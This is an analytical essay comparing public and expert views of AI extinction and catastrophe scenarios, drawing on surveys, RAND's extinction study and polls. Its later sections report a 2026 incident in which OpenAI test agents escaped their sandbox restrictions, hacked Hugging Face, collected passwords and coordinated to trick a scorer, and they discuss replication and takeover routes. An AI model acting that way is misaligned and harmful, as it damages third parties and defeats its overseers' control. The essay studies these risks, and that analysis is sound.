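The surveys of American voters and of Germans supplied the scenarios, and people tend to go along with what a questionnaire suggests. Those without an opinion have the most reason to. When McClain and colleagues asked whether AI was more likely to harm or to benefit people personally, 33 percent of the public said they were unsure, against 9 percent of experts. The sliders in the voter survey had no "unsure" option. The median voter also finished in about ten minutes, which left at most 16 seconds for each of the 38 questions about AI, too little time to work through how a terrorist would make a pathogen.

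However, a general habit of agreeing would raise every rating, so it can't explain why voters rated extinction and collapse so much lower than other scenarios, or why their ratings exceeded the researchers' by more on misuse than on the rest. The sliders' starting position is also evidence against this explanation. Both sliders began at the bottom of the scale, so voters who left them there would have lowered the averages, if those answers were counted.

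A more serious problem is that the wording may have made some scenarios easier to imagine than others. The question about autonomous weapons mentions hydroelectric dams, nuclear power plants, airports and sporting arenas. The one about biological and chemical weapons has no such list, but it specifies an actor, a means and a harm, which is more than most people write in an open answer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that emotive subjects such as terrorism may have alarmed the voters. They also suggest that the researchers may have had incentives to play down risks they contribute to, but the data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

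Some evidence suggests that concrete descriptions raise ratings. Naming a specific cause probably doubled the median estimate of extinction among the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) point to another case in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. Participants in an earlier survey were asked about the risks of chatbots in general terms and considered most of them unlikely. Li and colleagues described particular incidents, and their participants considered nearly all of them likely. The two surveys differed in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that concrete descriptions raised the ratings. An easy test would be to show some voters only the words "terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon" and others a detailed story.

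Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers, and about 1.5 percent took part. Those who did came from around the world, had an average age of 32, and were 84 percent men. The voters were all American, had an average age of 44, and were nearly half women. In both groups that McClain and colleagues surveyed, women worried more about AI than men did, so the gap between voters and researchers could partly reflect the larger share of men among the researchers.

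The gender makeup of the expert sample seems to explain only a small part of the gap in the survey by McClain and colleagues. In that survey, 56 percent of experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected this. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would have been about 50 percent, which closes only about a sixth of the gap. Female experts were also well above men in the general public, of whom 22 percent expected a positive effect.

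More importantly, machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of biological weapons or power grids. Voters who rate such attacks as more likely than these researchers do aren't necessarily contradicting the people who study those threats. The risk specialists on the 2026 Delphi panel gave weapons and cyberattacks about a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, though they used a different scale and a much broader definition of catastrophe. Voters may well be closer to risk specialists than to machine-learning researchers on this subject, but a survey would have to ask voters and risk specialists the same question to find out.

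Despite these reservations, the American result suggests that although few people mention biological or cyber scenarios when asked about AI, they don't dismiss them when they read them. Failing to mention these scenarios is therefore poor evidence of disbelief. Doubt is a better explanation for why people don't mention extinction or takeover by AI, because voters rated those scenarios far less likely than the others.

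### Not thinking of a danger and not believing in it

The 2023 voters and the people who answered the open questions described earlier were different groups, and many in the second group were British. A better test would take a single sample and randomly assign who sees the scenario. Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did this in August 2025 with 960 Americans, but for everyday harms.

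The study used 24 short stories about a fictional chatbot called Waso, many based on real incidents. In one, you are cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and ask Waso for recipes. About half the participants read only the beginning of their story, described something that could go wrong, and said how likely it was. The others read the whole story, in which Waso suggests a recipe containing nuts without any warning, and rated how likely it was that something similar would happen in the real world.

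Participants who had to think of a failure themselves mostly named bad output. About 28 percent described poor or unsatisfactory answers, and 27 percent described hallucination, where a chatbot makes things up. They rarely mentioned malicious use, although it is common in reported incidents. But participants who were shown failures caused by the way people use AI, including malicious use, tended to rate them as likelier than other failures.

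This is the clearest evidence that people can overlook a danger they would readily believe in. It has weaknesses, most of which Li and colleagues point out. Most of the stories cast the reader as the person using the chatbot, and few people would describe a crime when asked about their own dinner party. The failures caused by users also include students getting Waso to write their essays, which every participant who read that story rated as very likely, so cheating may account for much of the high average. Also, 93 percent of participants already used generative AI, a far higher share than in the general population.

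The eight experts in the study checked that each story illustrated the intended kind of failure. They did not rate how likely the stories were, so the study can't show whether the public is more or less worried than the experts.

Pew Research Center's June 2025 survey shows a similar pattern for a different worry. About 15 percent of US adults volunteered the erosion of human abilities and connections as their main reason for rating AI's risks as high. When asked directly, about half of adults said that AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and about half said it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. The comparison exaggerates the effect of prompting, because Pew asked for a reason only from people who rated the risks as high, and others may have shared the worry without putting it first. Even so, the open answers alone would greatly understate how many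 people hold this view.

It is less clear that the same applies to mass death. Participants in the Waso study tended to rate physical harms, such as injury or loss of life, as less likely than other consequences. The malicious acts in the stories were also minor compared with terrorism. In one, a student generated conspiracy theories in class, and in the other, a journalist invented a fatal train accident. People who find those stories believable may not find an engineered pandemic believable. The voter survey suggests that many would, but it lacks the random assignment that makes the Waso study convincing.

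### AI that copies itself or gathers resources

None of the 18 scenarios that voters rated describes autonomous replication or resource acquisition. The closest is AI taking over the world's governments. A system that did so would probably have copied itself and gathered resources along the way, but the question covers only the takeover. The survey therefore can't show whether voters and researchers disagree about either pathway.

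Brauner and colleagues came slightly closer to asking about replication with the statement that in ten years AI "can recreate itself". Experts rated its likelihood at +12 on average and the public at +21, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups considered it risky, with averages of +60 for experts and +52 for the public. If respondents took the statement to mean copying, the German public found the idea about as believable as the experts did, which would mean that people overlook the danger of replication rather than reject it.

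But "recreate" could also mean that an AI system designs its successor or repairs itself after damage. The experts answered in English and the public in German, so the wording may not have been ambiguous in the same way for both groups. The statement also leaves out what makes replication difficult, such as finding and paying for computers to run on. A person could agree with it simply because software can be copied, without believing that an AI system could stay out of its developer's reach for a year.

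No statement matches resource acquisition that closely. The statement that AI "runs companies" involves control over money, and both groups thought it more unlikely than likely (−25 for experts and −7 for the public). But a company's owners might appoint an AI system to run it, which differs from a system gathering money nobody meant it to have.

A useful question about either pathway would need to spell out the steps. It might describe an AI system that earns money online without permission, uses it to rent computers, and copies itself onto them before its developer can switch it off. Researchers would need to ask people for their own ideas before describing the scenario. They would also need to offer "not sure" as an answer, because few people have probably formed an opinion on whether a chatbot could get past a cloud company's identity checks.

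## Whether popular scenarios could cause extinction

Americans choose nuclear war most often from YouGov's list of possible causes of extinction. When people talk about AI itself, they mention robots, conscious machines and lost jobs. Experts give some of these ideas low ratings. In the German survey, for example, they thought it unlikely that AI would be conscious or consider humans a threat within ten years. An expert may rate a scenario low because they doubt that a weapon could kill everybody, or that the machine would have a motive to use it. They may also accept the whole scenario and rate it low only because the question was about extinction.

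### RAND's study

The US research organization RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread.

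They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of civilization. They set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. They examined how an AI might exploit three threats that people commonly regard as existential.

| Route | Main obstacle | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Too few warheads to reach everyone or ruin all farmland | No plausible way to cause extinction |
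| Pathogens | Isolated communities would escape the first outbreak | Cannot rule extinction out |
| Climate change | Someone would have to make vast amounts of a potent gas in secret | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, lists three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could deliberately give AI a role in launch decisions. AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, with propaganda that makes a strike seem necessary or with false technical data. Or it could take control without permission, most likely through computer networks.

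The argument against extinction applies even if nobody stops these scenarios. Vermeer supposes that an AI somehow launches all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world. The warheads could not hit everyone directly, because people live in too many places. Even if the AI aimed at the areas with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Some people would therefore probably survive the fallout and the nuclear winter (the cooling caused by smoke blocking sunlight), and they might eventually repopulate the planet.

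A more intelligent AI would make little difference, since it would have the same warheads to launch. The effects of a nuclear winter are less certain. Nobody has lived through one, and the comparison with the meteor shows only that a nuclear war would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, not how much ash humans could survive.

Pathogens worried the team more. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000. A pathogen would have to infect everyone and kill all but one person in two million to leave only 4,000. The team still thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could spread it around the world quickly.

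The AI would then have to reach and deal with the communities that had cut themselves off, while the power stations and data centers it relied on were losing their staff. The report predicts that this infrastructure would shut down once enough people had died. It could not determine whether this route was a likely extinction risk.

Vermeer thinks ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. He estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Vermeer and his RAND coauthors call this a "potential falsification of our hypothesis", but say they don't know how AI would be instrumental in it. Neither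 OpenAI nor Anthropic includes this scenario among the main dangers for which it sets thresholds.

The study supports the claim that killing everyone would be extremely hard, but not the stronger claim that no AI could do it. Its evidence for the hypothesis was much stronger for nuclear weapons than for the other two threats.

### What an AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

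- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or missile launchers;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running after its human maintainers were gone.

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He doesn't think this justifies halting AI development, because people also want its benefits. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for new pandemics, which would help whether the attacker was an AI or a person.

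The team judged each route separately, but an attacker might combine them. According to The Sociable, the team notes that a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centers. The team also warns that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. A nuclear war could therefore contribute to extinction even though the warheads alone would not kill everyone.

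### Objections to the study

The Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch group that had earlier surveyed Americans about extinction, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The group objected that RAND's team had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and that the team had in effect tried to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves.

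The objection is sound but limited. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same difficulty in risk analysis generally, distinguishing catastrophes that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Analysts cannot assign a probability to a catastrophe they haven't identified. Testing three routes could therefore refute RAND's hypothesis if one of them worked, but it could never prove that no route exists.

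One reader of the Observatory's reply asked for an example of a method that RAND had missed. This was a fair request, because nobody can check a method that hasn't been named. The Observatory mainly argued that an AI would not have to kill everyone at once, because it could take control first. It did not propose a new weapon.

Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the Netherlands' nine million, and was followed by the country's surrender. It argued that an AI that had gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked to kill everyone else, and might order some people to kill others. The same reader objected that this changed the question, since RAND had studied ways of killing everyone, not ways of taking over. The Observatory answered that genocides show that people are much easier to kill once they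 are under someone's control.

On this point the Observatory has the better argument. The pathogen route is difficult largely because people would hide and organize a defense, and a population already under an AI's control might not be able to do either. But the Rotterdam example is misleading about how easily an AI could *gain* control. By the time of the bombing, the German army had been fighting in the Netherlands for four days and was able to occupy it. An AI would need some equivalent of that army, and the Observatory's figure of 0.01 percent doesn't include the effort of getting one.

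### Robots and automated armies

RAND's team did not examine an army of robots as a separate route to extinction. Robots appear in the analysis mainly to do physical work, which is closer to the work of laboratory technicians and electricians than that of soldiers. To make and release a pathogen, an AI would need either human helpers or robots that could handle many kinds of task. To keep running after its human maintainers died, it would also need a way to keep the electricity on and the computers working.

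People disagree about whether an AI would even need humanoid robots. The Observatory thinks it could hire people instead, perhaps with money stolen from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. A reader added that drones might already be good enough to spread disease. If so, an AI could do a lot of damage without humanoid robots, although paid helpers would be no use after everyone else had died.

Unlike a warhead, an armed robot can keep looking for survivors. But an AI would need factories, fuel and spare parts to field millions of such robots, and governments would have a good chance of noticing. A robot army therefore seems more plausible as something an AI might build after taking control than as its way of taking control.

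Militaries might also build an army that AI systems could use, connecting them to weapons they would otherwise have to seize. The news site Common Dreams quotes a group of AI experts who warned that in an open conflict AI systems "could threaten with or use autonomous or biological weapons". The experts saw this as a continuation of existing trends, since people are already automating military activity, biological research and AI development. They argued that humans would find it difficult to intervene if the systems were skilled enough.

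Autonomous weapons can also do great harm while obeying orders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes them as a misuse risk, alongside biological and cyber risks. Drones also appear in at least one expert model of extinction. In Chin's pathway, which is based on a fictional scenario, a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) creates biological weapons and builds drones. Chin thinks such pathways lack detail because the people who discuss them focus on preventing such an AI from existing or on making sure it shares human preferences.

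Experts who take robots seriously as an extinction risk usually combine them with something else, such as a pathogen or a war that humans began. They doubt that a robot uprising could cause extinction on its own.

### A machine that hates people

Nuclear weapons are a doubtful means of extinction. Popular scenarios also get the cause wrong when they assume an AI must hate people to destroy them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system can behave catastrophically without consciousness, hostility or any intention to harm people. Its designers might have specified its objective badly, for instance, or it might have learned the wrong goal, like the agent in the coin experiment.

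*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out the reasoning behind the rogue-AI pathway. It compares the first step to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. He was harmed without malice, by getting exactly what he had asked for. People who gave a powerful AI a faulty instruction would presumably try to correct it once they saw the results, but the AI would have a reason to resist, just as it would have a reason to avoid shutdown. If it had also improved itself until it was far more capable than humans, it would probably succeed.

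Each step is open to challenge, and the last one assumes an AI that nobody has built. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who thought it more probable that such an AI "simply doesn't care about us much either way". He thought it might still wipe people out, because most goals could make use of resources that humans are using.

The popular and expert accounts still share an important element, which is a conflict between people and a machine that resists their control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts as loss of control the case where AI systems actively undermine people's control "in pursuit of their own goals". A film about a vengeful computer also shows a machine that pursues its own goals and stops people from interfering, so someone who fears that machine is worried about the same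 conflict, though wrong about the motive.

Based on RAND's findings, an AI's motive matters more than most safety researchers would expect. Vermeer writes that none of the extinction scenarios his team studied could happen by accident. An AI that hated humans would have an obvious reason to hunt down the last few thousand people on remote islands, but an indifferent AI might have little reason to do so.

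But an AI could aim for extinction without hating people. Someone who wanted everyone dead could give it that objective, or the AI could calculate that any survivors might one day switch it off. Altman's indifferent AI might cause extinction without having that objective. Humans have driven many species to extinction by taking over their habitats, without wanting to kill them, and an AI that covered farmland with power stations and data centers could do the same to people. RAND's three routes don't include this one. It would require an AI that already controlled much of the planet, and gaining that control would be the hardest part.

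### Mass unemployment

AI systems could cause mass unemployment while doing exactly what their owners want. Early evidence of job losses is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which writing jobs on an online platform fell by 2 percent in the four months after ChatGPT's release, while writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 percent. In another, demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, but demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent. In the United States, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen for younger workers but held steady or risen for older ones.

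Economists disagree about how AI will affect work, often because they make different assumptions about how capable it will become. Past automation caused real hardship for displaced workers, but in many cases wages grew strongly in the longer term. Some economists think AI could be different, because if it could eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people, wages and employment might fall a long way and not recover.

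Mass unemployment could lead to extinction only if people also lost political power. An economy in which machines did most of the work could produce more food than today's. People without jobs would starve only if those who controlled the machines refused to share, and if the unemployed could neither vote for a better arrangement nor provide for themselves.

Some experts think popular scenarios could lead to extinction. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, writes that humanity could lose all its power and die out, either quickly through a rogue AI or gradually. The contributor thinks this could be more likely than not. Job losses and lost skills are early stages of the gradual version, so a survey answer such as "everyone will lose their jobs" could describe the start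 of a path to extinction.

### How the outcome changes the ranking

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes: the death of all humans, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They say each needs its own argument. To show that AI could cause extinction, one has to explain why people would fail to stop the process, why nobody would survive or adapt, and why no group large enough to recover would remain. Evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster supports only the first part of that argument.

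A scenario's ranking can change greatly depending on which outcome is considered. If an AI started a nuclear war that killed one person in ten, 800 million people would die, more than a hundred times the several million deaths that Chin counts as catastrophic. That war would still rank near the bottom of a list of ways to cause extinction, and mass unemployment would rank even lower. Yet the Delphi panel, using a much broader definition of catastrophe, gave inequality and unemployment a higher chance than AI pursuing its own goals once mitigations were in place.

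RAND has published apparently different views of the danger. Its *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* describes loss-of-control risks as increasingly plausible, citing signs of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in advanced models. This is compatible with Vermeer's doubts about extinction, because people could lose control of AI and survive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even a permanent loss of control would not always end in extinction.

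Experts, too, often fail to distinguish these outcomes. Swoboda and colleagues found supporters and critics of the extinction warnings using "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. They propose reserving "existential risk" mainly for extinction. This would make many arguments clearer, but the term would no longer cover futures in which people survive without any say in what happens.

When YouGov asked Americans in 2025 which causes of human extinction were most likely, about twice as many chose nuclear war as chose a pandemic. RAND's team asked which causes were possible, and could rule out extinction by nuclear weapons but not by pathogens. Because the questions differed, the two results don't directly contradict each other. Someone could reasonably think a nuclear war far more likely than an engineered pandemic, but to choose it as a likely cause of extinction, they would also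 have to believe that it could kill everyone, and RAND's team found no plausible way for that to happen.

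## What tests and incidents show about the scenarios people seldom picture

Researchers can test parts of the four pathways that people seldom mention, although they can't test whether a nuclear winter would kill everyone. In July 2026, a test of one of these pathways turned into a real attack on another company.

### Cyber intrusion

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2023 the best models could do cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that by 2025 some could complete tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. In 2026 AISI added that the length of cyber tasks models could finish alone was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded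 its earlier trends. Such tests often leave out defenders, who may notice the intruder and lock it out in a real attack.

The July break-in began as a similar test. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It meant the agents (separate running copies of the models) to work alone and with restricted internet access. They got around both restrictions and, without any human directing them to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data.

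OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the records. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part in it.

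The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to cheat on the test. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version didn't check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

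A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents did recognize that they were acting outside their instructions. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and weighed this against its goal of finding a solution.

FrameWorks' interviewees attributed harm done by AI to either a glitch or a bad actor, and this incident fits neither explanation. No person was misusing the models, and "glitch" hardly describes several days of coordinated work by 700 agents. The incident also counts against one respondent's view that AI has no reason to take over because it feels no emotion. The goal of passing a test was enough to lead the agents to attack a company unconnected to the test, though this was not a takeover in the sense the respondent meant.

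The incident also complicates the argument about off switches. OpenAI could stop the agents and began to do so once it understood what was happening. But the main attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI staff had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

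OpenAI confined the outside investigation to the days around the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators say they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigators did not assess how far the security breach went. The count of messages is therefore probably more reliable than the explanation of why each agent joined in.

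AI systems can evidently break into a company without a human directing them. The incident provides little evidence about whether they could kill many people this way, because a company that stores datasets is a very different target from a power grid.

### Biological uplift

The best evidence on biological uplift is more reassuring, but also older. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public randomized trial on whether language models help beginners with this kind of laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with only the internet on tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. In the language model group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group.

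With about 76 people in each group, those percentages amount to four and five people. So few finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if ten people with language models had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

The individual tasks give more information because more people completed them. The group with language models did better on four of the five, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a moderate hindrance and also with more than a doubling. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the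 main result.

AISI's findings look more alarming. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, compared with using the internet alone. This is compatible with the trial, because AISI measured whether people could write a workable plan, while Hong and colleagues measured whether they could carry out the work. If the hard part is laboratory skill, as many specialists think, AI could greatly improve people's plans without improving their results much. But Transformer also reports that AISI's internal studies found novices succeeding at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. That would count as uplift only if they succeeded more often than similar novices without AI.

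The trial's participants used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The public evidence on those newer models is largely developers' own assessments. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (the safety report published with the models), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

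Anthropic's judgment concerns teams with money and training, while the trial tested beginners, so both could be right. But the trial deserves more trust. Hong and colleagues registered it in advance and had independent judges decide who had succeeded, whereas Anthropic assessed its own product against a threshold it had written itself.

### Autonomous replication

AISI tests self-replication by splitting it into component tasks, which models attempt in simplified, controlled settings. The best models' success rate rose from under 5 percent in 2023 to over 60 percent in 2025. AISI cautions that this doesn't mean a model could replicate itself in real conditions, where it would also have to avoid detection and keep itself running.

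A model that usually succeeds at each step of a task can still usually fail at the whole task. Suppose a model has to obtain resources, copy out its weights, install them on another computer and keep the copy running. If it had a 60 percent chance at each step, and the steps were independent, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time. It would eventually do much better if it could retry unnoticed, but it might get no second attempt if its first failure alerted its developer. Some steps are also harder than others. In early 2025, models could already rent cloud servers and copy out weights past simple security, but they struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

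The July incident provides some evidence from outside a controlled setting. None of the 16 events in OpenAI's timeline is a model copying its own weights to another computer. But the agents did gain use of other companies' computers, and a copied model would need computers to run on.

The agents also kept projects going without copying themselves. The agent that started the message board passed its work to a second agent, which had the same task and a larger budget and went on to coordinate hundreds of others. A plan could have survived the loss of the agent that began it, because the plan was written down where other agents could find it. Stopping every agent and deleting the messages would still have ended the plan, but would not have been enough if copies had been running on computers nobody knew about.

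### Resource acquisition

Before 2026, the main support for this pathway was the theoretical argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources. The July incident is the first well-documented case of AI systems doing something like this at scale.

| Resource | What the agents did in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Access | Collected passwords and gained administrator rights at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself |
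| Computing power | Pooled what OpenAI had given them and ran code on other companies' servers |
| Influence | Directed one another, but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people |
| Money | None, in OpenAI's timeline |

OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began seeking access, information and passwords that might be useful to the whole group. This closely matches what the argument predicts. The agents had a difficult goal, judged that more access would help, and acquired far more than their tasks required.

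But the agents may also have picked up the habit in training. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model had increasingly rewarded it for cheating by probing the systems around it. A model trained this way might look for passwords out of something like habit, without working out that they are useful for almost any goal. If so, a developer can try to prevent the behavior by no longer rewarding it, but changing the rewards might not be enough if any capable planner would arrive at the same behavior.

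Other behavior fits less well with the part of the argument about avoiding shutdown. Greenblatt describes agents recruiting "sacrificial" members of the group, which deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer. This makes sense if an agent puts the group's project ahead of its own score. But it still shows that a system can seek resources without trying to preserve itself, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a machine with a survival instinct.

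Nobody has observed an AI system holding on to resources for long while people try to take them back. OpenAI's repairs wiped one message board at the start of July, and agents had built another by July 8. But OpenAI had restarted its tests without recognizing what the board was for, so the agents were not resisting a determined effort to remove them. When OpenAI began stopping the runs on July 19, its timeline records no attempt by the agents to prevent it. A system that could earn money, rent its own computers and keep them when people tried to shut it out would be much more dangerous than the July agents, and the incident is only indirect evidence of how close anyone is to building one.

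### What Americans expected before July 2026

Before these events, Americans worried mainly about AI's effects on ordinary life. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, and 64 percent feared AI would cause job losses and 56 percent feared people would come to depend on it for thinking. In a March 2026 poll, 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

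Two polls included questions specifically about the end of humanity. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, reported by Android Central, 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction.

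The two polls don't show that concern halved in seven months, because one covered all adults, the other covered only registered voters, and their wording differed. Someone could think AI will "destroy humanity" by making people lazy and lonely, but extinction is harder to take figuratively. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked a different question and found 41 percent concerned that a technology would end the human race, but the question didn't specify AI.

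The 53 percent figure probably overstates firm belief. In the same poll, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. At least 24 percent must have rated both as likely. Both predictions could be true, but expecting both is odd enough to suggest that some people were agreeing with whatever they read.

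In The Argument's poll, the prospect of extinction also had little effect on voters' priorities. Only 6 percent ranked AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, and only about 2 percent both thought it likely and ranked AI that high. So roughly two-thirds of the voters who gave AI a high priority did not think extinction likely, and presumably had other reasons, such as jobs. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical to voters unless they see its effects in their own lives.

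### Reactions to the September warnings

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the post drew over 110 million views and describes the reaction as an online panic.

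Hubinger's estimate was close to what AI researchers had told the AI Impacts surveys for years. But many people had never seen such numbers, and Axios found that people outside the companies increasingly took them as a safety warning, as if an engineer had said that a plane had a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Others dismissed Hubinger's post as a blunder or as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. The view count can't show how many people took each position, and one person may account for several views.

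The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico from September 13 to 15, while the warnings were still in the news. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Politico added these together and reported that 63 percent "say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. A subheading in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) garbled the result further by reporting that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", an answer that only 26 percent gave.

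Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

| Date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| February to March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| May to June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% (registered voters) |
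| September 13–15, 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 30, 2026 (published) | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The rise from 27 to 73 percent could have occurred without anyone changing their opinion. Somebody who has thought since 2025 that AI has a 15 percent chance of killing everyone would probably not call extinction likely, but could reasonably call the risk moderate and say they were concerned about it. That person would be missing from the 27 percent but included in both September figures.

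Quinnipiac has asked a broader question more than once: whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent expected more harm in March, well up from April 2025. In September, after both the break-in and the warnings, the figure was 53 percent. This suggests that the events did not turn people against AI in general. They may still have had some effect, since someone could become more afraid of extinction and still find AI useful at work.

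Other repeated survey questions show that opinion was already souring. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, which only brought it back to about its 2023 level. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share who are angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. The August survey came after the break-in and before Coxon's resignation, but much else happened in the nearly two years between the two measurements.

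### Whether people now picture rogue agents

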